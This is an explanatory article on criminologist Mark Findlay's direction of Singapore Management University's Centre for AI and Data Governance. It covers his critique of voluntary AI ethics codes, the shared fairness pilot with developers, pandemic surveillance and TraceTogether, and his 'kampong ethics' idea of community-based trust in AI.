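# Mark Findlay on regulating AI and data, and the Singapore research centre Findlay directed

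## Who is Mark Findlay, and what did the centre do under Findlay's direction?

Mark Findlay is a criminologist and scholar of regulation who directed the Centre for AI and Data Governance (CAIDG), a research centre in the law school of Singapore Management University (SMU), from 2020 to the end of 2022. CAIDG studied how governments, companies and communities might control artificial intelligence (AI) and the large amounts of personal data that AI systems use and produce. Findlay argued there that ethics codes and company promises were not enough on their own, and that the people a technology affects should help design and regulate it.

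Findlay studied criminal justice before turning to AI. According to the Information Society Law Center's *Mark Findlay*, Findlay worked at the University of Sydney for over 20 years, holding the chair in criminal justice and directing the Institute of Criminology. While setting up a law school at the University of the South Pacific, Findlay wrote *The Globalisation of Crime*, which led to research on international and comparative criminal justice. Findlay later became interested in digital life because, according to Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Mark Findlay*, courts, police and prisons barely exist in virtual space, so anyone who studies social control has to work out afresh what keeps order there.

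Data governance means the rules and institutions that determine who may collect data, what they may do with it, and who is responsible when something goes wrong. A data subject is a person whom data describes or whose activity produces it, such as a courier whose app logs every delivery. Self-regulation means rules that an industry or group voluntarily sets and enforces on itself. For example, a company regulates itself when it publishes principles for its own AI products and checks its own compliance.

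### A centre founded to support a government council

In June 2018 Singapore's communications minister, S Iswaran, announced an Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, with the aim of getting industry to adopt AI in an accountable way. The same month the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), both state bodies, awarded SMU's law school $4.5 million after a competition among Singapore institutions. CAIDG opened on 24 September 2018. Its purpose, as Singapore Management University (2018) announced it, was to support the council's work and to promote "thought leadership" on AI and data policy. (The centre later gave 2019 as its founding year, for instance in SMU Centre for AI & Data Governance's *About*; 2019 was its first full year of work.)

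Goh Yihan, then dean of the law school, was the founding director. Goh could call on a panel of 16 experts, including two senior government officials and two Microsoft employees as well as academics and practising lawyers. The research plan had eight projects in three groups, and Findlay's was on how AI would change Singapore's labour force. The table lists the project leads named in the centre's June 2020 newsletter (SMU Centre for AI & Data Governance, 2020), with an example of the work under each heading.

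| Group | Project | Lead in June 2020 | Example of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and society | Trustworthy AI | Gary Chan | The ethics of care robots |
| AI and society | Privacy and data | Warren Chik | Data protection during the pandemic |
| AI and society | Labour force | Mark Findlay | Data and work on digital platforms |
| Specific industries | Autonomous vehicles | Chen Siyuan | Who is liable for a crash |
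| Specific industries | Dispute resolution | Nadja Alexander | The ethics of online court services |
| Specific industries | Finance | Aurelio Gurrea-Martínez | Automated financial advisers |
| Business | Intellectual property | Liu Kung-Chung | A conference on AI and intellectual property |
| Business | Trade | Henry Gao | How China regulates data |

By Goh's count, the centre's members produced 16 working papers and 12 research articles and ran 28 seminars in the first year. Most of this work was ordinary legal scholarship on how AI affects contracts, banks, courts and cars.

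### Findlay's three years as director

Findlay had been a deputy director from the launch and became director in early 2020, though accounts of the exact date differ. Lee Pey Woan gave 1 January in *Centre for AI and Data Governance Change of Directorship*, a notice Lee sent out as dean when Findlay's term ended. Goh, who handed over the job, gave 1 April in the June 2020 newsletter. April looks likelier because Goh wrote much closer to the event. It also fits the record of a meeting on 16 January 2020, which lists Findlay only as a professorial research fellow, although that record leaves out the deputy directorship too. Either way, the term lasted about three years and ended on 31 December 2022. Findlay stayed on as a research fellow until the end of 2023.

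The first new venture was the AI Ethics Hub 4 Asia, which Findlay launched with Josephine Seah, a research associate. They had noticed that programmers and engineers, the people who deploy AI, seldom took part in debates about ethical AI. The Hub therefore began with focus groups in which developers discussed fairness, a method Findlay and Seah called shared fairness. They also wanted firms to use the Hub to "road-test" ethical principles on real projects. The Hub stayed small. SMU Centre for AI & Data Governance's *Our Research*, a list of the centre's publications, has only two papers under the Hub's name, one from May 2020 and one from July 2021, both by Findlay and Seah.

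Findlay wrote in the newsletter that the centre had swiftly widened its research to advise on the regulatory problems that COVID-19 controls were creating. By June 2020 it had released five papers under a COVID-19 heading, and Findlay had co-written four of them. Two of those four dealt with surveillance and personal data in the pandemic. The other two were the shared fairness paper and a paper on platform work, whose topics were not specific to the pandemic. Findlay continued to write about the pandemic, comparing the uptake of contact-tracing apps in Britain and Germany with Alicia Wee in 2021. In 2022, Jane Loo and Findlay asked how arbitrary powers affect people's willingness to comply with control measures.

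The labour-force project narrowed to people who find work through digital platforms. Findlay and Seah wrote about the data that platforms extract from these workers, and Mabel Choo and Findlay followed with two more papers in 2021. That April, Nydia Remolina and Findlay published a theory of digital self-determination, the idea that data subjects should take part in managing their data without having to claim it as property. By the middle of 2021 the centre had papers on developers, phone users and gig workers, which shared a focus on people who have little say over the systems around them.

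On 16 June 2021 CAIDG gave that interest a name, AI in Community. It was a programme of research, policy work and public outreach, modelled on Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Singapore Management University (2021) listed five areas:

- Kampong ethics, after the Malay word for village, would place AI within social, industrial and commercial communities, so that people and machines stand in relationships of trust.
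- Work on smart cities would set AI and big data beside residents, in line with what the government calls its Smart Nation policy.
- Digital self-determination would let data subjects manage their data in safe data spaces.
- Open finance would bring digital finance closer to the customer. A person who changes banks, for example, could take their data along.
- Positive surveillance would examine how the monitoring that COVID-19 had made routine could coexist with privacy.

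Findlay based the case for the programme on trust, asking why Singaporeans happily board a driverless train on the Downtown line but fear a driverless taxi. Findlay suggested that people accept what they find beneficial and can understand, which would mean explaining risks openly and letting community attitudes influence design. Findlay added that much of the earlier work on ethical AI "could be said to have missed the mark" on what people care about. In the slides for the same initiative, *CAIDG's World-First in Researching AI and Big Data Regulation*, Findlay wrote without the hedge that much of it "has missed the mark".

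SMU's launch claims should be treated with some caution. It promised that AI in Community would expose problems such as machines rejecting job applications because of false information, and allow timely corrections, but these were hopes for a programme on its first day. SMU also presented the programme as a bid to make Singapore a global leader in "the race for Human-Centred AI", a competitive aim that fits awkwardly with village solidarity. Part of the programme was existing work under a new name. The topics it claimed to build on included automated vehicles, open finance and care robots, on which Chen, Gurrea-Martínez, Remolina and Gary Chan had already been publishing.

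CAIDG's publication list has 34 entries dated 2020 to 2022 under "AI and Society". Findlay is an author of 25, and all but four of those have co-authors, many of them the centre's own research associates. The other two headings, which cover business and specific industries, have 12 entries for the same years, none of them by Findlay. Gurrea-Martínez and Remolina continued to work on finance, Gao on trade, and Vincent Ooi on contracts and land transfers carried out by software. This count is crude, since it counts a book the same as a short working paper, but it suggests that Findlay dominated the centre's work on AI and society and left the other two areas largely to colleagues. The arguments about community and participation are best credited to Findlay and a small group of younger co-authors, because they were never the position of the whole centre.

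Findlay's work as director included more than publishing. Lee's notice also mentions membership of a global consortium on AI ethics and an online course on AI, law and ethics, which Findlay taught with staff of the British Institute of International and Comparative Law.

### State and company money

The centre behind this criticism of industry-led ethics depended on a grant from a government eager for industry to adopt AI, and used money from Microsoft to run its main regional forum. The forum began in early 2020. SMU Centre for Digital Law's *SMU-Microsoft Asian Dialogues on AI Governance* lists academic partners in Australia, India, Hong Kong, mainland China, South Korea and Japan. Singapore Management University thanks Microsoft for "a generous contribution" in *Leading Conversations on The Future of Governance*, part of its fundraising pages, but doesn't give the amount.

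A sponsor may have an effect without censoring anybody, just by influencing which questions come up. The organisers shared the themes of the first roundtable, held on 16 January 2020, with Microsoft and the academic partners beforehand, although according to SMU Centre for AI & Data Governance's *First Roundtable*, CAIDG led the choice of topics.

The state's interest was even clearer. Yeong Zee Kin, deputy commissioner of Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, opened that roundtable. Yeong had also been an assistant chief executive of IMDA, one of the centre's two funders, when CAIDG was launched. SMU Centre for AI & Data Governance's *Asian Dialogue on AI Governance* (2020) reports that Yeong considered it too early for legislation and described a policy of encouraging good corporate behaviour through conversation. Yeong listed CAIDG among the concrete steps taken so far, along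 with the Advisory Council and a model governance framework for companies, so by this account the centre was part of the soft approach that Findlay doubted.

On a panel with Yeong and Microsoft's Marcus Bartley Johns, Findlay replied bluntly that regulators were more interested in economic innovation than in safety or prudence. Findlay added that data protection law had not caught up with AI, and that law might be becoming a mask. In a later session, Findlay objected that large private firms were making money from data other people had produced, without those people's knowledge. CAIDG published the report of the meeting on its own website.

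At a later webinar, in October 2020, Findlay praised the Singapore government's integrated response to COVID-19 but pointed out that migrant labourers accounted for 55,000 of the country's infections, which Findlay put at 56,000. The labourers lived in dormitories where social distancing could not work, and nobody's predictive tools had flagged the danger. Speakers at another session in 2021 discussed the European Union's draft AI law and debated whether ethics could be a sufficient framework.

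This is fair evidence that neither sponsor stopped Findlay from criticising governments or technology companies in public, but weaker evidence of independence in general. Findlay's remarks about companies concerned large firms as a class and did not name Microsoft. If people avoided proposing a project for fear of upsetting a funder, it would not appear in the minutes of a meeting. Findlay also mostly criticised the absence of binding rules and public participation, criticism that a sponsor can tolerate without much difficulty.

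### From CAIDG to the Centre for Digital Law

Jason Grant Allen became director on 1 January 2023. He was a founding partner of an Australian technology-law firm and had joined SMU in August 2022. By August 2023 the centre had regrouped its research under data governance, emerging technology regulation and digital law. Community was no longer a heading, though it remained a theme for a while. In a paper the centre listed in January 2024, Zhang Wenxi, Allen and three colleagues proposed a community-centred way of auditing AI. The Microsoft dialogues also continued, with workshops on accountability, transparency and fairness. The largest event of Allen's first year was a symposium on online harms, which the centre ran with the Ministry of Law. In SMU Yong Pung How School of Law's *Shaping the Future of Law* (2025), the dean singled out the symposium as a milestone.

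In 2024 the SMU Yong Pung How School of Law merged CAIDG with its Centre for Computational Law, founded in 2020, whose researchers try to write legal rules in a form that computers can execute. Allen also leads the resulting Centre for Digital Law. The merger probably took effect late in the year, since the school still used the old name for a forum on 26 and 27 November. In its yearbook, the school gave the general reason that the new structure would help the centre cope with unpredictable technological, economic and political change. The centre has three research clusters on the digital economy, digital society and digital government, and a laboratory for the technical side of law.

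The new centre's idea of its subject overlaps with Findlay's more than the change of name suggests. SMU Centre for Digital Law's *Research Clusters* describes digital law as "the operational end of governance and ethics", where abstract principles become concrete rules. Findlay had complained of the same gap between principle and practice, but looked to communities at least as much as to legal technique to close it. Data protection also remains part of the centre's work. When SMU signed a cooperation agreement with the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, in March 2025, Allen told the think tank that data protection was fundamental to all the centre's research pillars (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025).

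The centre remains close to industry. The yearbook includes plans for an Industry Alliance. Companies would be members, and civil society groups and officials would attend closed-door meetings as observers. The events that the SMU Centre for Digital Law lists for 2026 include a copyright seminar with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, a roundtable on how Singapore governs fast-changing technology, and the International Conference on AI and Law, which met in Asia for the first time and drew more than 250 people.

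## Why did Findlay think ethics codes and self-regulation were not enough?

Findlay objected to relying on ethics codes alone. In *An Ecosystem Approach to Ethical AI and Data Use*, Findlay and Seah (2020) accepted that ethics can guide important decisions about AI, but argued that the codes of the time had little influence on the people building it. They first made the argument in a long working paper in May 2020, then published a shorter version.

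### From shared principles to ethics washing

By 2020 companies, governments and international bodies had published dozens of statements of AI principles. Findlay and Seah cite a review of 84 such documents by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, who found that the documents converged on transparency, justice, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but that their definitions of these principles and proposals for applying them differed widely. For example, two banks can both promise fairness when one means applying the same rule to every applicant and the other means approving similar shares of men and women.

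Companies including Google, Microsoft, IBM and Tencent wrote many of the best-known ethics documents. Findlay and Seah weren't surprised that firms wanted to take part in the debate about their own products, but thought it naive to expect them to keep to voluntary standards that got in the way of growth. A company that develops a product, writes the rules for it and checks its own compliance has a conflict of interest at every stage.

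This leads to the charge of ethics washing, which means promoting ethical principles to look responsible and avoid binding law. Findlay and Seah took the charge from earlier critics and extended it to industry alliances such as the Partnership on AI, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Facebook. They argued that such alliances reassure the public that shared ethics will prevail over competition. The charge is the hardest part of the argument to prove because it concerns motives. Companies certainly wrote the codes, but Findlay and Seah offered no example of their own to show that companies did so to prevent legislation. They also conceded that large companies sometimes accept a short-term loss to protect their reputation, for instance over facial recognition.

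Ethical principles rarely reach the engineers who make the detailed decisions, a problem Findlay and Seah set out to investigate themselves. They suggest that this is because the principles are too abstract for daily work and because academics who study ethics have too little contact with people who build software. They cite an earlier study of developers who knew about the ethical problems in their work but whose employers gave them no tools or methods for dealing with those problems.

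They saw the same weakness in Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework. The Personal Data Protection Commission, the country's data protection regulator, published this voluntary guide in January 2019 and revised it a year later. According to the framework, decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair. It covers a company's internal governance, level of human oversight, operations management and communication with the people affected. The second edition came with a self-assessment checklist and examples from companies, which made it more practical than most codes.

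Findlay and Seah complained that the framework addressed whole organisations and their senior managers, and had not reached engineers or users. Their own conversations suggested "moderate understanding and reserved uptake", and in the longer version they added that the reserve was particularly noticeable among government bodies. This was an impression from a pilot study, and they did not survey how many organisations had adopted the framework.

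They still wanted ethics to become an ordinary project requirement, like security or cost. But in the longer version they also wrote that ethics could not replace compulsory rules, and that nobody should leave major decisions about freedom, identity or civil liberties to voluntary codes. So they proposed better conversations, which might carry principles to the engineers, and outside regulation to deal with the conflict of interest.

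### The shared fairness pilot

Shared fairness was Findlay and Seah's attempt at the first remedy. They ran a pilot from November 2019 to April 2020, moving the discussions online when COVID-19 restrictions began. They held focus groups and workshops with young designers at a multinational technology company, consultants from private firms, and developers of state-sponsored AI.

Each conversation had three stages:

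1. Participants described their own work with AI and data, which gave them time to start trusting the group.
2. The moderator showed them published lists of principles. They compared these with their own idea of ethics and with their employer's training, and debated which principles should come first on a real project.
3. The group discussed who was responsible for ethical design and worked through invented scenarios about bias, unreliable data and accountability. They finished by looking for wording that would make sense at work.

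The wording mattered more than one might expect. When participants met the principle of non-maleficence, they regularly replaced it with "harm".

Findlay and Seah found that participants were interested in the subject and agreed that fairness was central. But participants were confused about who was responsible for ethical practice, and some were unsure whether ethical problems arose at their stage of development. They wanted help recognising and solving problems. They also felt that commercial pressure took away their own time to think. Findlay and Seah noted that big companies could afford specialist staff and training, while small ones tended to deal with ethics only when a crisis came up.

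The longer version also includes participants' comments. One said that on a contract for another company there was "little room for thinking about ethics" because the priority was meeting the terms and the deadline. A participant also described reporting a breach of a data-transfer protocol. Everyone, including the people who had drafted the protocol, continued to breach it because there was no other workable way to transfer the data and satisfy the contract. When participants suggested remedies for bias, such as removing gender from the data, nobody mentioned the fairness toolkits that IBM and Google had launched with some publicity.

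Some comments don't support the argument. One participant thought competition prompted companies to be ethical, and another said an ethical reputation attracts the best workers. If they were right, market pressure can encourage ethical conduct as well as discourage it. Findlay and Seah themselves offered managers easier recruitment as a reason to support the conversations.

Suppose a contractor is building a model that ranks loan applicants for a bank. A week before delivery, the contractor notices that among people with similar repayment records, the model approves 70% of men and 55% of women. The gap may come from biased data or a small sample, and finding out which would take two weeks. The contract sets a delivery date and an accuracy target, which the model meets. The bank has promised fairness in its ethics code, but the code does not name anyone who may delay a release. The contractor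 tells the team leader, who assumes that the bank has checked its data, while the bank assumes that the contractor has tested the model. The model is delivered on time, as the contract requires, without anyone investigating the gap.

With shared fairness, the team, and ideally the bank, would start by going through the decisions that affect fairness, such as which data to use and which comparisons to run before release, and agreeing who answers for each. Findlay and Seah stress that people share responsibility only for the particular decisions they take part in. The contractor would then know whom to tell, but still could not move the deadline. If the bank insisted on the deadline, probably only a contract term or a legal duty to test for discrimination would change the outcome.

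Findlay and Seah recognised that ordinary employees have limited control over what they build and that managers may not want to give up power. A manager who joins the conversation can hear about junior colleagues' problems first-hand, but may also discourage them from speaking. The theory behind the method resembles the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that norms should emerge from inclusive discussion without coercion, but few people can discuss their employer's deadlines under those conditions.

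The pilot's evidence is also thin. Findlay and Seah cited confidentiality and did not disclose how many people took part, which organisations they came from or when the groups met. They did not seek a representative sample, and the comments they published are restructured notes rather than transcripts. They also did not measure whether anyone worked differently afterwards. In May 2020 they wrote that the pilot had "confirmed" that the conversations help professionals apply ethical design. In the shorter version they claimed only that the method had the potential to help, which fits the evidence better.

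### What the pandemic changed

During the pandemic, Findlay turned to the citizens whose phones and movements governments were suddenly tracking. They had less say than engineers, who can at least raise doubts about an ethics code with a colleague. In *Ethics, AI, Mass Data and Pandemic Challenges* (2020), Findlay, Loke and colleagues compared the measures in Singapore, China and elsewhere. They accepted that the measures were needed in the short term, but worried that states and companies would get used to sharing data on this scale and that emergency monitoring would become permanent.

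Singapore's stay-home notices show why consent was little protection. People under a 14-day notice received text messages at various times of day and had an hour to report their location through their phone's GPS. Officials also telephoned and asked for photographs of their surroundings. Findlay and colleagues argued that compliance did not amount to consent, since refusal could be a crime. The government also had not needed new powers of search or arrest, because the Infectious Diseases Act already allowed health officers to enter premises and arrest people without a warrant.

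TraceTogether, the government's contact-tracing app, was designed to be less intrusive. Phones near each other exchanged temporary identifiers over Bluetooth and stored a record of the contact. If a user tested positive, the Ministry of Health asked for those records. The app did not collect users' locations, and installing it was voluntary at first. SafeEntry, a separate check-in system, was compulsory at offices, shops, schools and places of worship, according to the Civil Service College's *Contact Tracing Tech Across the Data Life Cycle*.

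Findlay and colleagues also found a gap in the law. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act, with its rules on consent and on using data only for a stated purpose, generally does not apply to public agencies. Other laws do, including one under which an official who knowingly or recklessly discloses data without authority faces up to a $5,000 fine, two years in prison or both. But some of the government's rules on keeping and sharing personal data were in internal manuals that the public could not read.

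Findlay and Remolina (2020), in *Regulating Personal Data Usage in COVID-19 Control Conditions*, proposed ways to close such gaps. They wanted firewalls between databases and expiry dates built into the technology, so that data would be deleted automatically once the reasons for collecting it had gone. They also proposed an independent COVID personal data commissioner to hear complaints, settle disputes over access and license the technologies. Special units under the commissioner would write and apply the detailed rules for each technology. Findlay and Remolina also wanted volunteer and community groups to have a lasting role in keeping people safe.

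The units would follow a model called enforced self-regulation, which the criminologist John Braithwaite set out in 1982. Under this model, an industry still writes much of its own rulebook, but an outside agency can enforce it. Findlay and Remolina expected the objection that a new agency would be costly, and replied that an existing data protection body could house it.

### Thick rule of law as a support to ethics

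In July, Findlay (2020) generalised this in *Ethics, Rule of Law and Pandemic Responses*, which proposed the rule of law as a "parallel and supportive" direction alongside ethics. *Rule of Law, Legitimacy and Effective COVID-19 Control Technologies* (Beqiraj, Bisoyi and colleagues, 2022), which Findlay co-wrote, explains thin and thick versions of the rule of law to policymakers. The thin version concerns how a state makes and applies law. Laws should be clear and public and apply equally to everyone, and people should have access to fair courts. The thick version also sets requirements for what the law contains, above all that it protect human rights and comply with international law.

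Findlay emphasised two things that ethics codes lacked. One was participation, meaning that citizens help to form emergency policy. The other was what Findlay called actionability, meaning that people can get a remedy when the state infringes their rights. In extracts that the SMU Centre for AI & Data Governance reprinted in *COVID-19 Responses* (2021), Findlay wrote that enforcement distinguishes the rule of law from ethical principles, which depend on voluntary compliance and "perhaps a touch of reputational shaming". Findlay treats legal remedies as part of the thick version of the rule of law, whereas Beqiraj and colleagues include access to justice in the thin version.

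Choosing the thick version makes sense given the stay-home notices. Health officers' powers were in a published statute that predated the pandemic, so they would have largely passed a purely formal test. Beqiraj and colleagues argue that thin definitions are less likely to restrain arbitrary power and so less likely to earn trust. They admit that even a thick definition may not capture everything that makes people trust a surveillance technology.

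Legal remedies also have limits. Findlay and Remolina had already warned regulators against neglecting migrant workers' hostels and slums by concentrating on places where people could enforce their rights. A right to sue is less useful to people without a lawyer. This may be why Findlay paired participation with legal remedies, although participation can be hard to organise in an emergency.

### TraceTogether as a test

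Wee and Findlay also argued on practical grounds that distrust made surveillance technology less useful and less accurate, so including citizens would help control the disease as well as protect their rights.

Some Singapore residents did distrust government tracking. South China Morning Post's *Why aren't Singapore residents using the TraceTogether contact tracing app?* (2020) reported a Blackbox Research poll in which 45% of respondents had heard of the app but not downloaded it, mainly because they did not want the government tracing their movements. Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies surveyed 1,537 residents online, between 22 April and 19 May 2020 according to The New Paper's *Less than half of residents agreeable to phone tracking to fight virus* (2020). *Singaporeans ready to give up some privacy for safety* (Tay, 2020) reported that just under half would accept phone tracking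 without their consent for contact tracing, and nearly six in ten supported using cameras to monitor people's movements.

Singapore residents were uneasy about data collection before TraceTogether existed. Ong and Loo (2022), in *Gauging the acceptance of contact tracing technology*, used a pre-pandemic survey that asked residents how concerned they were about the government and businesses collecting different categories of personal data. For most categories, respondents worried less about the government than about businesses, but their concern about the government was still moderately high. People with higher incomes, more education or more perceived exposure to AI tended to be more concerned about the government collecting their health history, location and information about their friends on social networks. The survey can't show how people reacted to TraceTogether, but it suggests that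 Singaporeans' well-known trust in their government did not extend automatically to their data. The study is a chapter in *Regulatory Insights on Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of research for policymakers that Findlay edited with Jolyon Ford, Josephine Seah and Dilan Thampapillai.

Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the Smart Nation programme, said in June 2020 that TraceTogether data was purely for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations under the Criminal Procedure Code. Balakrishnan told Parliament the next day that he had not thought of the Code when he gave the assurance. On 2 February Parliament amended the COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) Act to restrict police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including terrorism and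 kidnapping.

Findlay and Remolina had warned in 2020 against keeping pandemic data as "a stalking horse for all kinds of other social control preferences". They were right that authorities might put the data to other uses, but they were writing mainly about surveillance that outlives an emergency. Here the police relied on an ordinary criminal statute that already allowed them to use the data during the emergency, and an expiry date in the app would not have changed that.

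The TraceTogether case supports Findlay's view that a promise needs legal force, because a minister's assurance did not bind the police but a statute did. It is less clear that the case supports the thick rule of law, since the original police power was also lawful and Parliament narrowed it without abolishing it. The case also shows that a state can get high uptake of a technology without first settling people's doubts. More than 70% of residents were using TraceTogether by December 2020, after the government had introduced a series of measures.

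### "Ethics plus" and the case for voluntary guidance

By early 2023, Findlay had stepped down as director and ChatGPT was widely used. In *What will ethical AI governance in the age of ChatGPT look like?*, Findlay told Hirdaramani that many of the data protections people expected from ethical practice had "just disappeared" during the pandemic. Countries were now moving towards "ethics plus", ethical frameworks backed by stronger legal controls. Findlay was newly worried that people were giving chatbots large amounts of information without knowing where it went or how the companies might profile them.

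Singapore's regulators had instead chosen to supplement ethics with testing. IMDA, one of the centre's two funders, offers AI Verify, a toolkit that companies can use to check their claims about an AI system against international principles. Its technical tests cover qualities such as fairness, explainability and robustness, and companies can show the resulting report to customers.

Wan Sie Lee, who directed this work at IMDA, told Hirdaramani it should stay voluntary because what counts as fair or safe often depends on the use, and governments have to balance regulation against innovation. By inviting companies to join a pilot, Singapore could collect good practice, build benchmarks and offer them to international standards bodies. This argument is reasonable, particularly for a new technology. A law that required fairness without an agreed way to measure it would be as vague as the codes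 Findlay criticised. Findlay and Seah also held that fairness depends on the decision at hand.

Findlay called AI Verify a good starting point that might still be too top-down, because a company could pass the tests without its principles reaching the developers. An irresponsible company could also test what it did well and leave out the rest. The second criticism is more damaging, because better tests would not solve the problem as long as companies could choose which to run, and companies with serious problems to hide have the least reason to volunteer.

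Singapore has continued to build on voluntary guidance. In January 2026 IMDA published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which covers systems that plan and carry out tasks with limited supervision. Companies can choose whether to follow it, although existing law still applies to what their systems do.

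## What does it mean to place AI within a community?

Findlay wanted communities to do some of the work that ethics codes had failed to do. From 2021, Findlay and Willow Wong, another CAIDG researcher, developed this idea under the name kampong ethics. Singaporeans use "kampong spirit", or village spirit, to mean solidarity among neighbours.

In *Kampong Ethics* (2022), Findlay and Wong take their definition of community from the legal theorist Roger Cotterrell, who sees it as social relationships of trust. Under this definition, people who live in the same block of flats but never speak may not be a community, while couriers who warn each other about an app's unfair penalties may form one even if they live far apart. Placing AI within a community means bringing its members into decisions about how the AI is designed and regulated.

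Findlay and Wong reject the idea that one ethical code, often imported from the West, can reflect every community's priorities. Findlay told Hirdaramani that Buddhist societies, for example, might emphasise compassion more than rights, while Malaysia and Singapore might emphasise solidarity. Hirdaramani notes the drawback that companies would have to adapt their products to each country's rules. In a November 2021 talk for the IEAI, an AI ethics institute in Munich, Findlay also argued that codes imposed from above have too little impact on production because they do not rest on a shared understanding of what matters.

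Findlay and Wong define the Asian mode of governance as "whichever that can effectively stimulate and maintain shared trust" among the people affected. This avoids stereotypes about Asian values, but institutions outside Asia could also meet the definition. It is also based on results, so a government that kept people's trust by hiding its failures might qualify.

### From knowledge to cooperation

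Findlay expected people to learn where AI is in use and why, and then to influence its design and limits. This would lead them to trust it and therefore to cooperate.

Singapore Management University illustrated the first step with breakdowns on the city's trains. It blamed part of the inconvenience on commuters not knowing about the maintenance AI's warnings. Commuters who knew might have taken a bus.

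For the second step, the university imagined people discussing where AI is appropriate. They might accept a robot that assists a surgeon but refuse a robot dentist. In *Why do robots have smiley faces?*, an essay for The Straits Times, Findlay (2021) proposed listening to people's fears before introducing AI and passing them on to designers and policymakers. Findlay also asked who should decide when only humans should provide intimate health care. Under the proposal, patients would have modest influence on this question, since they could voice their fears but others would decide.

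The later steps need evidence that participation produces trust. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, offers some in *Communal AI for a Plural World* (2025), which credits over 100 collaborative meetings with raising trust in the presidency from 9% in 2014 to more than 70% by 2020. But Taiwan also elected a different president in 2016, so the meetings can't explain the whole rise, and Tang is not a neutral judge of them.

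People can also cooperate without trust, as the high uptake of TraceTogether showed. Findlay's own group recognised this in *Trust in robotics* (Zhang, Wong and Findlay, 2022), which discusses power as another force that can drive the deployment of social robots (robots that interact with people).

Findlay conceded that trust is difficult to measure. Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) have since tried to measure it with behavioural experiments. SUTD's *AI You Can Trust* (2025) separates trust in a technology from trust in the organisation that produces it. The distinction would have been useful for TraceTogether, since a resident could trust the Bluetooth design and still doubt the government's promise about the police.

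### How trust is supposed to regulate

Findlay and Wong (2021) argue in *Trust and Regulation* that trust is itself a regulatory force that directs how people and machines live together. Most regulators instead treat trust as a result of good rules or as something that helps a product sell. Findlay and Wong see trust as emerging from healthy social bonds. In their account, emotions matter because they influence ethical decisions and help people come to share trust.

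Suppose a care home is choosing a robot that watches for falls. The residents say that a camera in the bathroom would humiliate them. The designer, who has met them and wants to keep their goodwill, uses a floor sensor instead, though no law requires it. If the home later adds a camera secretly and the residents find out, they stop cooperating, which gives the staff a reason not to try it again. Here trust affects conduct before and after the decision, much as a rule with a penalty would.

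It works in this case because the designer knows the residents, who can withdraw their cooperation. A person whose bank uses a scoring system bought from a foreign supplier has neither advantage. Findlay and Wong also want technology to take an active part in bonds of mutual trust, which is harder to make sense of. A robot can be reliable, but only the people who deploy it can make a promise and answer for breaking it.

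Wong and Findlay developed the approach further in *Robots in Community* in September 2021. In March 2022, in the paper on trust in robotics, they and Zhang Wenxi set out a "Decision to Trust" model. It begins with the human user, who has a general disposition to trust or distrust and also learns from experience. The setting matters too, and the process forms a loop, so trust is never permanently settled. The model explains why a technically excellent robot may still fail. For example, a hospital patient who has just had bad news might not want to deal with a machine.

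*Regulation and trust* (2026), by Bernardo Rangoni, David Levi-Faur and Koen Verhoest, distinguishes five possible relationships between regulation and trust: they can be unconnected, substitute for each other, undermine each other, complement each other or reinforce each other. Findlay, who called for binding controls alongside ethics, wanted them at least to complement each other. Singapore's policy leans towards substitution. According to the Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure*, the policy's premise is that "demonstrable trust can do some of the work" of a comprehensive AI statute, on top of existing laws. An official could cite Findlay and Wong to support that premise, even though Findlay was asking for stronger law.

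### The driverless train and the driverless taxi

Findlay's Straits Times essay begins at Promenade station, where a small boy admires a cleaning robot's smiley face before everyone calmly boards a driverless train. Airline passengers are just as relaxed about the autopilot. But many people fear driverless cars in the city, even though human error causes most road accidents. Findlay thought such fears often rested more on imagined risks than on actual ones.

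The comparison is less favourable to the driverless taxi than Findlay implied. A metro train runs on its own track, away from cyclists and pedestrians, and an airliner has pilots in the cockpit, while the taxi has to predict what strangers will do. People may be right to be more nervous about the taxi. The failings of human drivers also don't show that a particular machine drives better.

The train example also doesn't show that participation creates trust. Passengers had no influence on the design, and few could explain the signalling. They probably trust the line because of its record and because there is an operator to blame. This fits Findlay's suggestion that people accept what they find beneficial, but familiarity and accountability seem to explain much of the trust that Findlay attributed to community involvement.

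In a public dialogue on driverless vehicles, held in Singapore and four partner cities, participants compared three models, including fleets for hire and public transport. SUTD's *What do Singaporeans want from Driverless Mobility?* reports that they liked public transport best, and that Singapore found it more desirable than any partner city did. Since all three models were driverless, people evidently cared about the service as well as whether a computer was steering. Safety, cost and shorter journeys mattered most to them. Poon and Jayasekera, in *From Smart Mobility to Trusted Mobility*, similarly argue that efforts to win trust should move "from performance to personal relevance".

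Grab, a ride-hailing company, has since carried thousands of passengers on free autonomous shuttles in Punggol, a residential district of Singapore. People who sign up for a free ride are not a fair sample of the public, but SUTD's *The free ride on an autonomous shuttle is not the point* makes a better argument for Findlay's approach. It argues that people must trust the transition as well as the technology, and mentions new measures to prepare taxi and private-hire drivers for other roles. A taxi driver may share a passenger's confidence that the shuttle will stop in time but still oppose it because it threatens their work, and explaining the technology will not resolve that objection.

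### Stories as data for a wise city

In *Reflection on Wise Cities and AI in Community* (2022), Findlay and Li Min Ong, a research associate at the centre, applied the kampong idea to urban planning. They criticised smart-city plans for concentrating on technology and data and neglecting social infrastructure. Sensors record what is happening now but little of an area's history, so decisions based on them could destroy a neighbourhood's culture without anyone noticing. A "wise city" would also use what residents know from living there, including how a place feels.

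Findlay and Ong proposed to collect this knowledge as stories, which AI-assisted technology would help to curate and share, and to include them in the information used to guide the city. Suppose sensors show that few people cross a small square, and planners want to turn it into a car park. Among thousands of recorded stories, the system finds several from elderly men who have met there every morning since their wives died. The planners now know that these men use the square as a meeting place, but they still have to decide how much that counts against parking. Findlay and Ong offered no rule for weighing the two, though they wanted the decision process to be open.

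They didn't report building or testing any such system. They cited digital storytelling projects that already engaged local communities and preserved their culture as precedents. The work was shown at the 2022 World Cities Summit, where Singapore Management University's *AI in Community* (2022) described aims and research areas but no working tool.

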